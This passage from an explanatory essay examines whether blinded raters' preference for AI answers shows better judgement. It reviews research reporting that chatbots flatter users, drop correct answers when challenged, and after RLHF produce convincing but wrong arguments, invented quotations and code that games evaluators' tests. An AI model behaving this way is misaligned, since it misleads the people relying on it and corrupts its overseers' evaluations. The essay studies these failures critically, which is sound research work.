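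The models are also old. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports HealthBench figures in which even GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap successor, outperformed GPT-4o. More medical knowledge would not have helped the models much with naming conditions, though, because they already did that almost perfectly when they had the full scenario. It could have helped them with choosing an action, which they got right only a little over half the time on their own.

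Newer systems would need to interview users better, and the AMIE results suggest that training can teach them to. But tests of interviewing skill have to use real people. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the participants, the simulated users did better than the human ones, and their results were only weakly related to how people had done with the same model and scenario. Exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do. For some scenarios, models scored above 80% on medical licensing questions about the condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using them got the scenario right.

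## Training on raters' approval: flattery and convincing errors

Chatbots trained on people's ratings may do well in blinded studies partly because raters like sycophantic answers and convincing mistakes. A sycophantic answer agrees with, flatters or sides with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. There is good evidence that raters often like both kinds of answer, but researchers disagree about whether training on ratings makes them more common. The blinded comparisons with experts can't show how much these answers contribute to the chatbots' lead.

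### Early evidence on agreement and length

The first detailed studies date from 2023 and used models that are now old. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. All five praised a text more when the user claimed to like it. They also often gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

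The makers of all five had used human feedback in training, so Sharma and colleagues examined what such feedback rewards. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's collection of human preferences and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature influenced the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

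Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the difference between the two scores split into 23 parts. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice. Raters were also more likely to choose an answer if it was truthful.

No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A change of that size would turn an even split into 56 to 44, or 0.24 in log-odds. ChatGPT's lead over the physicians on Reddit was 1.30 in log-odds, so it would take five or six features of that strength, all favouring the chatbot, to produce it. But training can exaggerate a small preference, because a model may learn to agree with the user nearly every time.

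In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. Crowd workers chose between an answer that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time. A similar bias could count against a physician's reply that is correct but only 17 words long.

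The researchers made this test deliberately difficult by telling a model to write sycophantic answers and keeping the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The result shows that raters can prefer a well-written falsehood, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot gives them one. The crowd workers also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and people who did might have been more tempted by an answer that agreed with them.

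Training had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt the user's wrong beliefs or repeat the user's mistakes. But during Claude 2's training, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. It was already sycophantic before that stage of training began.

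Length is easier to measure than flattery. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained small language models on three sets of preferences, grouped the answers by length, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. In the set with long answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained among answers of similar length. For conversations 27% remained, and for technical questions 53%.

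Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything but length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is the target length, which was 156 tokens for the general questions. At that setting, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64 and one of 156 tokens scores 1, whatever it contains. The model trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. On the other two sets, the two methods came within one percentage point of each other.

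The judges in these comparisons were AI models that simulated human raters. They may have been biased towards length themselves, but they didn't simply pick the longer answer. The model trained on the formula averaged only 118 tokens on the general questions. When the researchers instead took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model led the length-trained model to be more descriptive instead of repeating itself. If so, rewarding length may also improve some other qualities. Training of this kind could help explain why ChatGPT wrote four times as much as the physicians on Reddit.

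### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Convincing errors are a bigger problem for blinded comparisons than longer answers, because a rater can easily notice length but doesn't know the error is there. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training on raters' approval, using two tasks with known correct answers.

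In the reading task, a model received a question about a story and two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them which version of the model had written an answer.

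Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, one with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
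|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers the evaluators approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' errors before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' errors after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, although the evaluators approved more of their answers. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The last two rows count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in accepted errors can't be due to a change in which questions the model got wrong.

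The answers suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In a question about free access to research journals, it supported a wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier version, whose mistake was easier to find.

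Wen and colleagues ruled out a few simpler explanations. The evaluators put in about as much effort after the models' training as before, and most of them made more errors. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

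### The dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model rarely received enough of the story to answer the question. The software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text was too short to settle the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

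A model in that position can learn to sound correct but not to be correct. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up.

They then cut the stories again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell during training. They concluded that reward hacking, which they define as rising reward combined with falling accuracy, had disappeared. Wen and colleagues' concern was broader, since a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat could also be getting better only at persuasion. The comparison between full and cut stories is more informative because it suggests that the same kind of reward can improve accuracy when the information is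 available.

Chandna and colleagues had limited computing power, didn't retrain with the task-specific reward and didn't repeat the human study. When they checked the programming task, they found that the software had truncated about a third of the problems, a less severe fault. They say Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic, since human judges often can't read everything either. This defence has some merit, but Wen's team didn't mention in the original paper that the stories were cut, and presented the set-up as standard practice.

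The human results still support a narrower claim, that people accepted more errors from a model after training that rewarded persuasive arguments whether or not they were true. How far this applies to a commercial chatbot depends on who rates its answers and what they can check. In Shekar and colleagues' study, lay readers trusted inaccurate medical answers almost as much as accurate ones, so training on lay readers' votes alone would be fairly close to Wen and colleagues' conditions. It would not be close to those conditions if the voters were physicians with time to look things up.

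### Advice that takes the user's side

Personal advice seldom has a correct answer to check against, but it can still leave the recipient worse off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots take the user's side and what happens when they do. The paper appeared as a preprint under the same title in 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026.

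One of their examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was wrong. According to The Decoder, the top-voted human commenter explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered no, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

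Cheng and colleagues put three kinds of text to 11 models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and had a language model judge whether each reply endorsed the user's actions:

| What the models received | Number of texts | Endorsement by the models |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% more than the human rate of 39% |
| Reddit posts whose author the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% |
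| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | 47% |

The paper's main finding is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This matches the plain average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points. If the figure in the first row is also in points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in general requests for advice, compared with 58% if it is a relative increase.

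For the first and third kinds of text, these rates cover only replies that clearly took a position, which a typical model did for just 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The Reddit posts had a human endorsement rate of 0% because the researchers selected posts on which the community had ruled against the poster, though some individual commenters may have disagreed. Still, a chatbot that sides with half of these posters is much more lenient than the community they asked.

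Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined being the author of one of four such Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight turns. The chatbot took their side in one group and challenged them in the other. The table shows how much higher or lower the first group scored on seven-point scales:

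| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, source label also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
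| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave better ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also had participants write to the other person in the conflict. Of those who received a challenging reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received a supportive one. The supportive replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

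These experiments also separate the verdict from the tone, which few of the blinded studies managed. The first one combined approval and disapproval with either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. The tone did not significantly affect the rated quality or people's willingness to make amends. Participants preferred being told they were right, so their choice here depended on substance rather than style, even though the advice they preferred was probably worse.

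Participants rated replies 0.64 points higher in quality when they thought a person had written them. But replies that sided with participants made them less willing to make amends by about the same amount, whether the replies were labelled as human or AI.

The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and someone whose friend treated them badly may be right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the community had already judged the person who posted to be in the wrong, but participants had no real relationship at stake. Participants were also measured straight after the advice, so the results don't show whether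 anyone's relationship suffered.

Even with these gaps, this is the closest test of whether people prefer advice that is bad for them, and it suggests how sycophancy could affect comparisons with human advisers. Wenger and colleagues found that recipients rated AI replies to their own troubles 0.26 points higher for empathy than human replies, also on a seven-point scale. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, outright approval was rated 0.46 points higher for quality than outright disapproval. Taking the recipient's side could therefore in principle produce a lead like the one Wenger and colleagues found, even if the advice were no better. But real answers by a chatbot and a columnist rarely differ as much as approval and disapproval. GPT-4 and Appiah, for instance, gave the husband with the trust fund the same main advice.

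Sycophancy seems less likely to explain the medical results. A question about bleach in the eye gives a chatbot little opportunity to side with the patient, though it could still flatter patients by reassuring them too readily.

### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

A version of this problem reached the general public in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. As well as flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

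The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

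The users in that trial were the recipients of the answers. Recipients know their own situation better than an onlooker does, but they are also the ones the answer flatters, so they may be worse judges of whether it is too agreeable. Chandna and colleagues make a related distinction. They accept that training on users' feedback has led commercial systems to mislead people, but doubt that training on paid annotators' feedback has the same effect.

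OpenAI's explanation is the company's own early assessment. It gave no figures and didn't report testing the thumbs-up reward separately from the other changes. The withdrawn version can't explain the blinded results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which predate it. But the episode does show that a model can get good ratings from users while behaving in ways its developer considers harmful enough to withdraw it.

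### When models become sycophantic

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that preference training is the main cause of flattery. The study tested three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first test challenged the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The second counted how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology. The third measured how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice, for example by validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

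These are the average scores of the three models, calculated from the paper's figures. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| | Text prediction only | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

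Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the average change was about 0.3 points. The largest increase was in protecting the user's self-image, and it came when the models learned to imitate example answers. The first column is only roughly comparable with the others, because models at that stage needed a different prompt and often produced incoherent text. The second and third columns are easier to compare and hardly differ.

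The late rise in agreement with users' opinions came mostly from OLMo 3, which went from 81.8% to 93.5% after preference training had ended, during a stage that rewarded answers a program can check. Sycophancy in a model therefore doesn't prove that raters taught it to flatter.

Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. The datasets that triggered it most were all collections of example answers. The researchers treat this as suggestive, since a dataset can trigger the pattern without making a model more sycophantic.

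Yang and colleagues' conclusion shifts responsibility from raters to the developers who choose the examples. But people's approval can influence those examples too. OpenAI describes its own example answers as "written by humans or existing models". If an existing model had already learned to please raters, a new model could learn to do the same by imitating it, without preference training of its own. Contractors who write model answers may also write what they expect a reader to like. Yang and colleagues' comparison of training stages can't detect this indirect influence.

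The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), probably far fewer than a leading commercial system, and their preference data differ from the thumbs-up votes of millions of ChatGPT users. The results are therefore compatible with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. We also can't infer from them how sycophantic the leading chatbots of late 2026 are. Cheng and colleagues did test commercial products, but the ones they name, such as GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, are no longer the newest.

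### What else ratings reward

Raters sometimes have good reason to prefer agreement, because many users are right and an honest adviser will agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used, using a method that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Counting how often raters choose the more agreeable answer therefore exaggerates how much they reward flattery.

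Training on ratings can also make models more accurate, as it did for InstructGPT. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, a reward based on general human preferences raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. Raters probably also approve of clear explanations and consideration for the reader, and both help someone who has to act on an answer. So even if training on ratings produced all of the chatbots' lead over experts, some of that lead could reflect real improvements.

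Developers now also train against flattery. According to a Longterm Wiki copy of OpenAI's first statement, the company planned to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. In a later account, OpenAI added that it was building sycophancy tests into its release process and would block a launch over such behaviour even when user trials looked good. These are promises, not results, but they make it risky to assume that every new chatbot flatters as much as GPT-4o did. A newer model could also give better advice but score worse with raters because it challenges people more often.

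The blinded studies can't separate these effects, because each tested a finished chatbot. Terwiesch and Meincke suggested in 2023 that researchers test models without RLHF, and the released stages of the models that Yang and colleagues used would make this fairly easy. Raters would compare an expert's answer with answers from the same model before and after preference training, all written to the same length. Separate experts with enough time would check every answer for errors, and some recipients would report weeks later how the advice had worked out. If the model already beat the expert before preference training, that stage couldn't be the main source of its lead. If the lead appeared only afterwards, researchers could use the error checks and the recipients' reports to tell whether the answers had improved or had only become more appealing. The earlier version should already have learned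 from example answers, because a model trained only to predict text would often fail to answer the question. Since both versions would have learned from those examples, the test would still miss any flattery the model had picked up from them.

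## Whether being preferred shows better judgement

The results of the blinded studies seem to support a simple argument:

1. Raters who don't know who wrote the answers prefer the AI's answer to the expert's.
2. Raters' preferences track the quality of the answers.
3. A better answer shows better judgement in whoever or whatever wrote it.
4. Therefore the AI has better judgement than the expert.

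Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. Terwiesch, for example, thinks AI has no moral capabilities, although his raters slightly preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's when they had to choose. So he must doubt either that the raters could recognise good advice or that giving it takes good judgement.

Raters in most of the blinded studies preferred the AI's single written reply, though there were exceptions, such as the Croatian eye clinic study. The premises about quality and judgement are harder to defend.

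### Recognising an expert without knowing the answers

If two people give you conflicting moral advice, you can't tell who is the better adviser without knowing whose advice is right, and if you knew that, you wouldn't need an adviser. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem, and it arises even if moral experts exist. Experts could recognise each other but don't need each other's advice, and the people who do need advice don't know enough to check it.

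Raters in the advice-column studies were in much the same position. If they couldn't already tell good moral advice from bad, it is unclear why their votes would be evidence that GPT-4's advice was good.

People can recognise experts in other fields they know little about, usually by results. A householder who can't fix a boiler can tell whether the plumber has fixed it. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, give the example of two dermatologists who disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, which a biopsy can settle. Drawing on the philosopher Sarah McGrath, they argue that often neither an independent check of this kind nor a consensus of experts can resolve a moral disagreement. No test can show whether the husband with the trust fund should confess. The credentials problem is less serious for the medical studies, because researchers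 can check a diagnosis even when the patient can't, as they did with AMIE.

McGrath has also written about moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it. It is normal to take a pharmacist's word about a dose, but it seems odd to believe that you wronged your brother only because a columnist said so. A good answer to a moral question should therefore give reasons the reader can assess.

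This suggests a partial solution to the credentials problem, because it is often easier to recognise a good reason than to think of one. A rater might never have considered that the husband's secret affected how hard his spouse chose to work, but could see that it mattered after reading it in GPT-4's answer. However, raters are unlikely to notice a consideration that both answers leave out, or to know when an expert had a good reason to omit a consideration. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral experts can't counsel non-experts without knowledge of moral theory. If so, raters can't identify an expert just from a few sensible paragraphs on one dilemma.

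Adding more raters helps only if each one is more likely to be right than wrong. Schuster and Kilov discuss the Condorcet jury theorem, which makes this precise. If each of three raters independently has a probability p of picking the better answer, the probability that the majority picks it is

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.6 this gives 65%, and for p = 0.4 it gives 35%. With 101 raters, the figures are about 98% and 2%. A large panel is therefore almost certain to be wrong if its members share a mistaken standard. Schuster and Kilov's example is a society that wrongly thinks it right to endanger the old to protect the young, perhaps because its culture glorifies youth. A narrow confidence interval around a preference vote shows that similar raters would vote the same way, but they would also do so if they all made the same mistake.

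### Where approval is the standard

One could reply that for some tasks, quality is whatever informed people approve of, so the answer they prefer is better by definition. If people who know the language and the context find a joke funny, it is hard to see what a further test would measure.

This view is most convincing for comfort. A bereaved person is the best authority on whether a message comforted them, even if a psychologist thinks it was badly written. But most raters in the emotional support studies weren't recipients, so they were only predicting how a recipient would feel. "Informed" matters too, because some people would feel less comforted if they learned that no person had written the message. A recipient who feels better today can also be wrong about whether the conversation will help them next month.

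In medicine, a patient's approval settles whether an explanation was clear to that patient, but it can't settle whether the dose was right.

Raters' preferences are weakest as evidence of better judgement when the advice affects third parties. Someone who asks whether to stop speaking to a sister may be delighted with the answer, but it also affects the sister, who doesn't get to rate it. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy showed how far approval can diverge from good advice in such cases, since people gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise. Even a fully informed recipient isn't the right judge in these cases, because what is best for them may be unfair to someone else.

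David Hume defended a more demanding version of the idea in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. He accepted that beauty depends on how people respond to a work, but he did not count everyone's response equally. His standard was the joint verdict of good critics, who have good sense, fine perception, practice in judging and comparing works, and no prejudice. He illustrated fine perception with a story adapted from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask, and one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom of the emptied cask.

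Blinded raters meet one of Hume's conditions rather well, because hiding the author removes a common prejudice. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had 556 people compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, with GPT-4's attempts at the same literary styles. Participants picked the passage that matched the style better. They chose GPT-4's 55.3% of the time without labels and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels, but correct labels reduced this to 47.8%, giving Queneau's passages the majority.

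Hiding which answers came from AI doesn't give raters practice at judging them, and most lay panels have little experience of comparing medical or ethical advice. Preference studies also usually lack independent evidence to confirm afterwards that the differences raters perceived were real.

### Trained and general readers of fiction

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how much a reader's training matters. Writers from leading US creative writing programmes and three AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. A group of 28 people with training from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and a group of 516 college-educated people from Prolific then compared the excerpts blind.

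The AI models first worked from the same instructions as the human writers. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

They report the results as odds ratios. For writing quality before fine-tuning, the MFA-trained readers' ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for the human excerpts. That overstates it. The ratio divides the odds that readers choose the AI's excerpt by the odds that they choose the human's. In a choice between two texts, each of these odds is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds:

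odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Here p is the share choosing the AI. A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers preferred the human excerpts by about 2.8 to 1. The formula reproduces the four probabilities that the paper gives for the fine-tuned model, so it should be about right for the others:

| Share choosing the AI's excerpt | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the author's style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
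| Writing quality, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Match to the author's style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |
| Writing quality, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, general readers preferred the AI's writing on quality, while MFA-trained readers preferred the trained writers' work. If the study had included only one of these groups, its conclusion about who writes better would have depended on which group it chose.

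The trained readers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. On an index where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement on quality before fine-tuning was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. The general readers' majority for the AI was statistically solid, but it came from a slight shared leaning among people who mostly disagreed about individual excerpts.

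There is some evidence that the trained readers were Hume's good critics and that the general readers missed the faults. The more confidently a software detector identified an excerpt as AI-written, the less the trained readers liked it, whereas this made little difference to the general readers. But features of style, particularly the density of clichés, accounted for only 16% of that effect, and the trained readers may also have recognised AI prose and disliked it for that reason. They were also comparing the AI excerpts with their peers' work, because the MFA-trained writers who produced the human excerpts served as readers too, though never of their own excerpts.

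Fine-tuning largely removed the features that made the AI's writing recognisable. The detector flagged 97% of the AI excerpts before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. The trained readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing, so they weren't hostile to all machine-written text.

The study shows that lay readers' preferences can be a poor guide to what trained judges would prefer, at least in literary prose. This doesn't mean that experts would reverse the results for advice. The clinicians who rated the Reddit replies preferred ChatGPT's, possibly for medical reasons. Advice is also meant to achieve something beyond the text, so even expert raters need outside evidence to check it against.

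### Professionals grading work in their own field

Raters for OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* had both expertise and time. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task involves making a product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by humans and AI models. They spent more than an hour on each comparison and had to explain their ranking. The online participants in the Ethicist pilot typically spent less than three minutes on each dilemma.

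These graders had the source files and could check the calculations and whether the work followed the instructions, so their preferences should reflect quality better than most votes in the advice studies. But two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Blinding was also imperfect, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Appearance also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1, the highest-scoring model in 2025, stood out for aesthetics such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy but scored lower overall. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work and inspect the layout. Some weight on appearance is reasonable, since a client may reject a slide with text running off the edge. But it means the preferred work isn't always the most accurate,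 even when professionals are judging.

Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. By April 2026 the scores were much higher, at 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). Counting ties as successes raises the models' scores somewhat. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 60%. Still, professionals won outright in only 15.1% of their comparisons with GPT-5.5.

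OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for its newest model, gives no comparable figure because its results tables leave out GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a separate version called GDPval-AA v2. In July it reported similar scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but that doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

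OpenAI designed GDPval and sells some of the models it ranks, so independent replication would be useful. The result is still better evidence of good work than a lay panel's vote, because expert graders can object to specific faults, such as a wrong total or a missing section.

### Persuading people without being more accurate

A rater who finds an answer convincing will usually think it's good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is risky. In its attitude experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had.

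The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI models and the debaters argued for the same positions, regardless of what they thought best, so the AI's advantage can't have come from better judgement about policy.

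The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Under this limit, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

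Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues take this to suggest that claims persuade whether or not they are true. The comparison is weak support on its own, because it rests on 13 averages and persuaders who make more claims usually make a larger number of accurate claims too. But they also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

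The ratings that people gave their partners bear more directly on blinded comparisons. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Software did the fact-checking, and its mistakes would make any real correlation look smaller. Even allowing for that, these people don't seem to have been good at noticing false claims.

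Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so being persuasive isn't much evidence of being right or wrong. Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Although Hume treated lasting admiration as a mark of real merit, this fading doesn't show whether the arguments were good, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

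### Separating style from substance with four texts

An ordinary blinded study compares the expert's substance in the expert's style with the AI's substance in the AI's style. To separate the two effects, a two-by-two design adds the missing combinations, the expert's substance in the AI's style and the AI's substance in a plain style. Here is a constructed example with invented average ratings from 1 to 5:

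| | Plain style | AI's usual style |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's substance | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| AI's substance | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The expert's original answer scores 3.2 and the AI's original answer scores 4.1, a gap of 0.9. To find out how much of it comes from style, compare the two columns within each row and take the average. For substance, compare the two rows within each column:

style = ((3.9 − 3.2) + (4.1 − 3.3)) / 2 = 0.75

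substance = ((3.3 − 3.2) + (4.1 − 3.9)) / 2 = 0.15

Style accounts for five sixths of the gap in this example. The averages are needed because the AI's style adds slightly more to the AI's substance (0.8) than to the expert's (0.7), so using only one row or column would give a slightly different split.

A real study would need many ratings to measure an effect as small as 0.15. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, about what Ruben and colleagues found for empathy, and each of the four versions gets n independent ratings, the standard error of each effect is 0.8/√n. With 100 ratings per version, the margin of error is about ±0.16, so researchers who measured an effect of 0.15 couldn't rule out that substance made no difference. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 would take about 1,000 ratings per version. The study would also need many different questions, because the AI's substance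 may be better on some and worse on others.

Even a precise result would measure only how raters respond to substance. If raters can't spot errors, they could rate the AI's substance 0.15 points higher even if it is less accurate, so the four versions need a separate fact-check.

The hardest part is restyling an answer without changing what it tells the reader. "You'll be fine" is a stronger medical claim than "you'll probably be fine." Adding "none of this was your fault" to a reply about a quarrel expresses sympathy but also blames the other person. Appiah warned the husband not to expect an easy ride, and a smoother version of that sentence might no longer prepare him for his spouse's anger. Reordering a list can also change its meaning, since readers tend to take the first item as the most important. Cutting text can distort an answer as much as adding to it, as in Garcia and colleagues'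 120-character rewrites.

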